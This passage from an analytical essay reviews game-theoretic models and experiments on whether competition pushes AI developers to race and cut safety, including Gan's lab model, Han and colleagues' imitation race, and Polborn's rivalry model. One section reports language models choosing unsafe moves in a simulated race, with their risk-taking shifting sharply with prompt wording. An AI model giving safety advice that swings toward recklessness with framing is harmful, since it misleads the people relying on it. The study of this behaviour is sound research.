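A higher cut-off, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The rival's progress will hurt the leader's profits in any case, so *β* drops out, and the leader only has to compare the danger with the growth it would lose by slowing down. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, this cut-off is 15% a year. The two cut-offs separate three outcomes.

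| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Below 5% a year** | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not |
| **5% to 15% a year** | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above 15% a year** | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not |

The participation claim holds when the hazard is low. A firm that agreed to pace could always do better by racing for good, whatever its rival did next. Even a hazard that counts as low adds up over time, and a constant 4% a year gives a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that endless racing is the only possible outcome at a low hazard, but only if the firms discount the future heavily enough.

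In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, joint pacing is worth ten years of current profits and joint racing is worth less than seven. But if a firm is level with a racing rival, slowing down alone puts it behind without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. This is the coordination game again, and in the bad equilibrium, where both firms race, the chance of disaster within ten years is 63%.

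When the hazard is high, fear stops the race even if the firms don't trust each other. A leader at the threshold does better by slowing down, even if its rival never will, because it gets some safe years before the rival catches up, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race forever. This is the clearest result against Vinge, but it holds only if one firm is ahead and the danger is large enough to outweigh all the growth that firm gives up.

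### How pacing holds, and when it comes too late

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to slow down and wait. Once they are level on the threshold, both advance with it. If one firm breaks away, its rival races after it, so the firm takes on the danger of a race without getting an easy lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can also deter firms from breaking away. Under this threat, each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race for ever after any breach. When the hazard never exceeds the higher cut-off, the threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer that to racing. The result also holds for many other relationships between profits and capability.

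The threat works only if firms notice a breach soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and finds that ruin is more likely when firms learn late that a rival has stopped.

Even firms willing to pace may not return to safety once they are too far past the safety threshold. If the hazard is 10% a year everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, two level firms will wait up to about 3.2 years for safety research to catch up. If the wait would be longer, they race on, because they would lose years of growth while still in danger. Since *g* is 0.5, each year of racing from the threshold adds a year to the wait, so after about 3.2 years of racing they no longer turn back. A hazard of 20% raises this limit to about 5.2 years. Fear is therefore most useful early, which is why Joy wanted relinquishment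 before an arms race began.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily above it, the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

The pacing firms also never stop for good. They build every level of capability that racing firms would have built, but later and with the safety methods each level needs. Vinge could therefore still be right that advanced AI will arrive, but the model contradicts the idea that fear can't affect how it arrives.

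### Three reasons to hurry

In the pacing model, profits and danger both depend on speed, but the model doesn't show how much of the pressure to race comes from wanting to beat a rival. Gan separates this motive from two others. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the labs spend half their computing power on this research, get from start to finish in 18 months, and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are mostly judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements.

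A month's delay gives safety research more time and so reduces the total hazard. Gan works out how large the reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, in which a reduction of 0.01 counts as 1%. A racing lab demands about 8.3% for each month, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because money that arrives a month later is worth less.
- The hazard externality accounts for 0.50%. Each lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it demands three times the reduction that would satisfy the industry as a whole.
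- The contest for the commercial prize accounts for 7.5%, because a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win. A lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

A rule that binds all the labs removes the last two parts. Together, the labs bear all the danger they create, and none gets ahead because they all finish at the same time. They should then accept a month of delay whenever it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25%. The table shows what happens when each cause of haste is present or absent.

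| | Computing power spent on capability | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **No hazard externality** | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest's share falls to 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives any reward for speed three times as much weight relative to the danger. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders.

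Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, so these numbers can't show that real labs care mostly about winning. The 7.5% is whatever discounting and the externality don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a month's delay is worth only 1.7%, and the contest has to supply about 1%. The contest's average share of the difference in risk then falls to 44%.

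When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, taking away the commercial prize would not slow the labs in the model below their assumed racing speed. They would still race because they discount the future and others would bear most of the harm. Surveyed AI researchers' median estimates, which Gan puts at 5% to 10%, are below this threshold, though they don't assume a race at full speed.

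Vinge explained the race almost entirely by competitive advantage. That explanation fits Gan's severe scenario fairly well but not the mild one. In both scenarios, the labs would choose to go far more slowly if a rule bound them all, so the race doesn't show that they want its outcome.

### Whether one side's restraint changes anything

The models disagree mainly about whether one side's restraint reduces the total danger or changes what its rival does. In the preemption game it does neither, because an equally dangerous rival takes its place at once. The risk of disaster is therefore the same whether or not a side holds back, so it doesn't affect the decision to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms race at an expected loss once there are more than a critical number of them. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues find that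 states can pause out of self-interest, and Root suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that adding a cumulative risk to a game between states could make cooperation possible.

Abraham and colleagues' game between countries can be used to calculate how much a rival's reaction matters. In a version with many rounds, the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. If it arrives, a country that accelerates alone gains 2 from its better chance of being first. In each round without AGI, that country earns 1.5, while countries that go at the same pace earn 1 each. If each country picks its pace permanently and can't react to the other, the shared cost of a risky AGI must be above 6.5 to keep them both at the slower pace. If both would accelerate permanently once either did, a cost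 above 0.65 is enough.

Accelerating is profitable in every round, as Vinge said automation would be. These ordinary profits, rather than the chance to build AGI first, account for most of the 6.5 required without reactions. A credible reaction reduces the required cost to a tenth because a country that breaks away earns extra profits only until its rival responds.

The labs in Gan's model are in between. If one of them slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three labs would bring. If the lab slows down by less, its rivals may not slow down at all. When the labs are nearly level, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what else they have at stake, and speed up if it is small. UChicago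 News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that if one company can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

A pause by one country might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe even if the other keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race between two countries in which one has a six-month lead. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, the chance is 29%, and if both pause it is 27%. But these results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI defensively. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if both countries keep developing until they finish.

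Such differences in risk can reverse a country's choice. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, survival is worth 1 to a country and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which two racing countries share equally. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If the chance of catastrophe is 40% when both race and 20% when only the rival does, a country whose rival is racing gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing, so it races. With the simulated risks of 80% and 29%, the leader would get −0.2 by racing and 0.51 by pausing. It should then pause even if it expects to lose all control, because racing would probably lead to a catastrophe that left it nothing to control.

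Accidents could provide some evidence about whether restraint reduces the danger. If serious failures occur almost entirely in the most capable systems, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for as long as its lead lasts, but slowing down doesn't help if a company is level with its rivals. If every developer adds its own danger, any one of them can reduce the total danger by slowing down. It would also help to know whether safety methods from one company work on another's systems, and whether the first safe AGI could protect people from a later, unsafe one, though nobody can test that in advance.

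Evidence about rivals' reactions is easier to get, but it can mislead. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, during which competitors may well continue at full speed. That would fit both the preemption game and the pacing equilibrium, in which followers race until they catch up. The two differ in what a follower does after catching up with a leader that has slowed down for safety. If the follower slows down as well, the leader's restraint has changed the race. Vinge's claim will look much stronger if the follower overtakes the leader without slowing down and later rivals do the same.

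## Whether competition makes developers cut safety

Vinge's safety claim is that competition will push developers that stay in the race to be less careful. In the 2013 model, teams give up precautions until a further cut would no longer benefit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more cautiously that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". For example, a company that delays a release for more testing could lose customers to a less careful rival.

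The 2013 model assumes that teams can work out their best choice. Real developers may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, and people under pressure may not choose the equilibrium strategy. Researchers have since modelled a race driven by imitation, then had people and language models take part in a version of it.

### A race in which teams copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing to complete *W* steps of development. Each round, a safe team pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. The teams also divide an income *b* from ordinary AI products each round, in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a much larger prize *B*, which they split if they finish together. But an unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it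 has earned. The probability of a setback is *p* for a team that is always unsafe, and half of *p* for a team that is unsafe half the time.

Suppose the race takes 100 safe rounds, the prize is 10,000, the income is 4 a round, safety costs 1 a round and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast. Two safe teams each earn half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 1 from ordinary products after paying for safety. An unsafe team facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds, so it earns 150 a round from the prize and 2.4 from products, while its rival earns only 0.6. Two unsafe teams each earn 75 and 2. If *p* is 60%, an unsafe team keeps 40% of its earnings on average, which gives these payoffs per round:

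| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 61.0 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but Han and colleagues don't assume that teams recognize it. They model a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs. Occasionally a team compares its average payoff with another's, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the team is to adopt its strategy. When half the population is safe, a safe team averages 25.8 and an unsafe team 45.9. At the imitation strength they use in their main example, a safe team that compares itself with an unsafe one at that point copies it 88% of the time. Unsafe play spreads until nearly every team earns 30.8, although each would earn 51 if all were safe.

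### When unsafe play spreads and when it does harm

Two limits on *p* determine the outcome when the prize is much larger than the income from each round. Unsafe play spreads more easily than safe play as long as

*p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*),

and teams that are all unsafe earn less than teams that are all safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The 3 in the first limit comes from adding up what each strategy earns against the two kinds of rival. A safe team earns half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. The unsafe team therefore earns three times as much in total, and earns it *s* times as fast. When *s* is 1.5, the limits are 78% and 33%.

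| Chance of a setback | What spreads | Effect on the teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Unsafe play | They earn more than if all were safe |
| **33% to 78%** | Unsafe play | They earn less than if all were safe |
| **Above 78%** | Safe play | They earn more than if all were unsafe |

Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in the middle range, which they call the dilemma zone. With the numbers above, the part of this zone where *p* is higher than about 67% is a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a team no longer gains by being unsafe against a safe rival. Unsafe play still takes over for *p* up to 78%, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses nearly everything.

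The lower limit should carry much less weight in policy than the upper one, since it depends on how Han and colleagues count earnings. Two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe teams, but the model averages earnings over the length of the race, and the unsafe teams' race is a third shorter. Averaging makes sense if a team can go straight on to another race, or if society gains a great deal from having the technology early. If earnings were totalled instead, two safe teams would get 5,100 each and two unsafe teams 5,133 each before any setback. A setback risk of 1% would then leave two unsafe teams worse off than if both had played safe, yet unsafe play would still spread up to a risk of about 66%. Either way, the calculation counts only the teams' earnings, so it leaves out any harm to the public that doesn't also reduce those earnings.

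Han and colleagues also examine two changes that might be expected to make teams more careful. In the first, a disaster takes the safe rival's earnings as well. This changes almost nothing in a short race, because a safe team facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has only 0.6 a round left to lose. The second change adds inspections. If an unsafe team has a 50% chance each round of being caught and losing that round's income, two unsafe teams earn 1.5 a round from their products instead of 2, which hardly matters next to 75 a round from the prize. In a race like this, a penalty must threaten the prize to deter teams.

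The result changes if the finish is very far away. Over a million rounds, the same prize is worth 0.01 a round, and teams earn mainly from their ordinary products. A third strategy now matters, in which a team starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. In a short race this strategy loses to an unsafe rival, because a team that falls behind in the first round never catches up. In a long race the copier loses almost nothing, and unsafe teams can't exploit it. Without inspections, copiers can hold off unsafe teams once the risk is above 25%, even though all the teams would earn more by being unsafe until the risk reached 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in a long race. This conclusion is fragile because their payoffs exempt the copier from setbacks even in rounds when it is unsafe itself. If a disaster takes the copier's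 earnings too, the 25% threshold rises to 50% and the excess caution disappears.

### Uneven competition, and customers who punish accidents

Every team in this model is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed teams that are always safe or always unsafe on networks, where each team competes with and copies only its neighbours. A grid in which every team has four neighbours gave almost the same results as the original model. A network in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest greatly reduced unsafe play and shrank the dilemma zone without eliminating it.

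The payoffs in the table suggest why. An unsafe hub's payoff from a safe neighbour falls from 61 to 30.8 once the neighbour copies it, while a safe hub's payoff from an unsafe neighbour rises from 0.6 to 51. Hubs earn more in total than their neighbours, so the neighbours tend to copy them, which benefits the safe hubs. Committing a few of the best-connected teams to safety could therefore move the whole population towards safety. In the very long race, committing only the largest hub, one team out of a thousand, was usually enough.

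But the benefit nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's earnings by its number of links, so it depends on teams comparing total earnings rather than earnings per contest. It also depends on the network having hubs. The few companies at the frontier of AI all compete with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network of a thousand firms.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different kind of model from Vinge's and reaches the opposite result. It studies firms that build products on a language model rented from a provider. When the language model gives bad advice or insults a customer, the firm that deployed it faces fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training therefore lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain to the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so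 competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, when two firms sell moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a given reduction in costs is worth a third more to a competing firm than it would be under coordination.

Even here, competition can lower total safety spending as well as raise it. Spending can fall because adding firms shrinks each one's profits and with them its reason to invest. The provider, whose position is closest to a frontier AI company's, may invest too little because it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of the value of a safer model. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that safety training never makes the model less useful, so the result doesn't refute Vinge, who was writing about precautions that make a system less capable.

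### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people would do, which none of these models shows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* also uses, two companies choose between safe and unsafe moves, and the one ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2 in this experiment. An unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the rival did, and it advanced the company 1.5 steps instead of 1.

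Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept its earnings regardless of how many unsafe moves it had made.

These rules give players a strong incentive to make at least one unsafe move. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player who makes a single unsafe move wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always being safe is never an equilibrium in their reduced version of the game. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium strategy among the four they consider is to start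 safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy leaves the player half a step behind, which is the safest position when winning carries such a high risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, people made unsafe moves 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

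The 10% group was added after people in the first two groups behaved differently from what the original model predicted. Its members acted unsafely 64.0% of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the players' backgrounds and the course of the race. The groups also differed in makeup, with about 69% of people in the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

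Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, using logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of an unsafe move. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. When a player's own last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to 65%.

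The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient on a player's lead was −0.296 per step (*p* = 0.048), so falling one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 57%. But this estimate applies only when both players had just played safe. When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the sign reverses, and being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. The coefficient also shrinks to −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis omits each player's first-round behavior.

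Even the estimated response to rivals depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In this type of regression, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both people were inclined to be unsafe anyway. They also warn that their estimates are associations, since each move depends on everything before it.

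Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about AI. First, players risked only their own outcomes, and people might take more care, or less, if their choices could also ruin a rival or the public. Second, players in every group had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but never the competition, so it can't show how many of the unsafe moves competition caused. A person playing alone might also have taken the extra 1.4 points a round. Measuring the effect of competition would require a group with no rival, or one in which the prize didn't depend on finishing ahead.

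### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared 60 player histories from each with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

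The models also responded differently to risk. The next table gives the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for the five models for which the researchers reported this breakdown. Each of their figures is based on 20 players. The first row gives the prediction of an evolutionary model in which strategies spread by imitation, as in Han and colleagues' race.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
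|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither the people nor any of these five models came close to the sharp drop the evolutionary model predicts. Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, came closest. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and in almost none at high risk.

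GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but for different reasons. The researchers trained a separate program on each group to predict its next move from the state of the game. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the program's predictive weight for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, at 51%. People also varied much more among themselves. When the researchers sorted the histories into eleven common patterns, people's histories fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two.

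The wording of the prompt could affect a model's choices more than the game itself did. The prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company that uses AI systems to help make safety decisions might therefore get very different advice from the same model in the same competitive position, depending on how someone worded the model's instructions.

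In races among three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, a pattern that resembles the human fear of falling behind. With a bold executive the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect that this reversal is an artefact, because unsafe moves are faster and players who were already reckless therefore tend to be in front. The same problem affects any estimate of position's effect from the human data.

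It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The seven models may have done much better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that a model was weighing speed against risk.

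### From a game to a company

The human experiment supports a conditional form of the safety claim, in which a developer cuts corners partly because its rival has. If companies behave the same way, evidence that a rival is being careful should make them more careful too, and a false rumour that it has stopped testing could make them much less careful. Vinge was less hopeful because he expected the more dangerous machine to win whatever any one developer did.

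The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a company. The participants played for a £2 prize over about ten rounds, chose between two moves and saw the exact risk on the screen. A company doesn't know how much danger it adds by dropping a month of tests, and it has customers, regulators and safety staff who may object. It may also stand to gain billions by being first. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than the participants and others less, so nobody can convert a coefficient of 0.607 into weeks of lost testing. That would require records of how long companies test their models with and without a rival close behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little evidence even on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

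Such records could still miss part of the danger, because a company can keep its whole safety programme and still develop AI too fast for the programme to keep up. In Gan's model, competition never reduces the 5% of computing power that each lab devotes to safety research, yet the race still carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab raises that share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54% if the race continues, and to about 4% if a common rule also limits the labs' speed.

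## Whether more rivals, or more hostile ones, raise the danger

Races differ in how many rivals take part and how much each minds losing, but Vinge's safety claim does not distinguish between the two. Governments can influence both. They can block a merger between AI companies, fund a new competitor, or reassure a hostile state about what they would do with a lead. In most formal models, hostility makes a race more dangerous, but extra rivals do so only in some.

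### How extra teams change the 2013 race

In the 2013 model, a team that knows nobody's capability gains the same from a small cut in precautions however many rivals it has, but the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins. One of two equal teams wins half the time and one of ten wins a tenth of the time, so the added risk from each team's cut shrinks as the field grows, and teams have more reason to be careless. With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the risk of disaster is zero for two teams, 60% for five and 80% for ten. When capabilities are public, extra teams add risk because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the leader, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. With the same enmity and *µ*, the risk in that case rises from 42% for two teams to 67% for five.

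Private information produces an exception. The next table shows the risk when enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, a value at which ability matters far more than risk-taking.

| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| **5** | 0 | 1.3% | 22% |
| **10** | 0 | 17% | 38% |
| **20** | 50% | 55% | 58% |

With private information, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-capability teams take risks in this version of the race, and that such a team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

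With two teams, a team takes every precaution if its capability is at least 1.5. The race is dangerous only if both teams fall below that level, which has a probability of 9%. With five teams, the pressure is greater, and a team needs a capability of at least 3 to take every precaution. But the race is then dangerous only if all five fall below 3, which has a probability of 7.8%. In a dangerous race, the best of five teams is also likely to be closer to the safe level than the best of two, so the average chance of disaster is one in six instead of one in three.

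The exception is narrow. In this example, the risk is lowest with four teams and is already higher with eight than with two. With ten, the pressure is so great that even the most capable team possible skips some precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. In their model, a merger only removes a team, but a real merger might also create a more capable team, whose lead would let it take more care.

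### A race in which two is the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals are enough to create serious danger and that adding more usually reduces it. Each player develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how loosely to restrict it. A looser version is stronger, but beyond some unknown limit it causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. If nobody crosses the limit, the players compete for a prize with what they have built. A player's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power α, divided by the sum of that quantity across all players. α measures decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in strength wins. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π for winning and 0 for losing.

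All the players end up with equally loose restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to match and become stronger without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the least careful player.

To see how loose they become, suppose that the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is proportional to the looseness of the least careful player. If one of *N* equally loose players loosens its restrictions by 1%, its chance of winning rises by α(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points and the chance of catastrophe rises by *p* percentage points. Winning is worth π, but only if there is no catastrophe, so the gain is π(1 − *p*)α(*N* − 1)/*N*². A catastrophe costs the player 1 plus its 1/*N* chance of the prize, so the loss is *p*(1 + π/*N*). The two are equal when

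*p*/(1 − *p*) = απ(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + π)).

A single developer would take no risk, since nobody can beat it. Adding a second developer creates the danger, but adding more reduces it. With more developers, a catastrophe remains almost as bad for each of them ("dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," as Polborn writes), while a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins.

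The equation rules out a gain only from a small loosening. A large one may still benefit a player when there are many players and the contest is decisive. The next table covers players that value winning a tenth as much as they fear catastrophe, with an α of 30. Its last column, calculated separately, gives the lowest risk at which no loosening of any size benefits a player.

| Number of players | Risk by Polborn's formula | Risk if no loosening of any size pays |
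|---|---|---|
| **2** | 42% | 42% |
| **5** | 32% | 38% |
| **10** | 21% | 34% |

Suppose ten players have settled at a 21% chance of catastrophe. If one of them loosens its restrictions by a tenth, the chance of catastrophe rises to 23%, but that player's chance of winning jumps from 10% to 66%. The gain is worth the extra danger to that player, so 21% is not an equilibrium. More rivals still lower the danger in this example, but by much less than the formula suggests.

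Even these figures are for the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since a player gains nothing from restraint when all its rivals are maximally reckless. If α is high enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, partly because players would reach it if they moved one after another.

Polborn's result also requires that π be no more than 1. A player with a π of 1 would be willing to give up certain survival without the prize for a gamble with equal chances of victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that gamble. If players valued winning so much that π exceeded 1, three players could be more dangerous than two.

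A more serious limitation is that the comparison holds the most reckless player fixed. Players may value victory differently. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which corresponds to a π of 0. In Polborn's model, the player with the highest π determines how reckless everyone becomes. Suppose α is 3 and two players each have a π of 0.1, so the risk is 6.7%. If a third player joins with a π of 0.5, all three match its recklessness and the risk rises to 22%. Each extra rival may make a small lead less valuable, but it also adds to the chance that some player places a very high value on winning.

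### Whether a careless loser endangers anyone

A year later, Polborn worked with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda on *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which more rivals raise the danger. Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so the firms go faster and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win.

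A simplified version that leaves out AGI's arrival date shows how both results can arise. Suppose *n* firms have equal budgets, and each spends a fraction *σ* on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of coming first is its share of total spending on speed. If it comes first, the chance of disaster equals its own *σ*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 1 in a disaster.

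If one firm raises its spending on speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by (*n* − 1)/*n*² percentage points. Winning is worth 1 − *σ* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is (1 − *σ*)(*n* − 1)/*n*². The extra danger matters only if the firm wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, and it then costs the firm both the prize and the damage from a disaster. The loss is therefore 2*σ*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

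*σ* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

With two firms, the risk of disaster is 20% and each firm expects a payoff of 0.20. With three, the risk is 25% and the expected payoff is zero. With five, the risk is 29% and each firm expects to lose 0.14, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one of the five withdrew, the risk from the other four would still be 27%, and the firm that withdrew would expect to lose 0.27 instead of 0.14, so it stays in.

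The simplified race has the same contest for the prize as Polborn's earlier model with an α of 1. In both, a small gain in strength or speed is worth less as the number of rivals grows. But in Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions adds to the danger even if it loses the contest, while in the simplified race, as in the 2013 model, a firm's carelessness does harm only if the firm wins. Each extra rival makes that less likely, so the expected harm from carelessness falls faster than the benefit.

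The better assumption for AI depends on what the winner can do. If the first superintelligence let its builder stop every other project, only the winner's precautions would matter, and extra rivals would probably make the race more dangerous. If several companies sell similarly powerful systems at the same time, a company in third place can still cause a disaster, so Polborn's assumption is more realistic.

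But Polborn also assumes that all the players face the same unknown limit, so ten equally loose players are no more likely to cross it than one. If the companies' systems could fail independently, each extra company would add to the danger. With a 2% chance of disaster each, two companies create a total risk of about 4%, and ten about 18%. AI companies use similar methods and probably share some weaknesses, so the truth is likely somewhere between these extremes. Polborn's result is therefore a weak argument for encouraging more companies to build frontier AI, though it shows that merging a crowded field into two close rivals could be a mistake.

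The effect of a new rival also depends on where its resources come from. In the 2013 model and Polborn's, a newcomer takes nothing from the existing competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool among the firms, which better describes companies competing for a limited supply of chips and researchers. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, the effect on the risk of disaster reverses.

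A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, even if it helped in a crowded one. Dziuda suggested combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, adding a publicly supported competitor that put safety ahead of speed could still encourage private firms to be more careful. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation while they race, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

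### Waiting for a rival to go first

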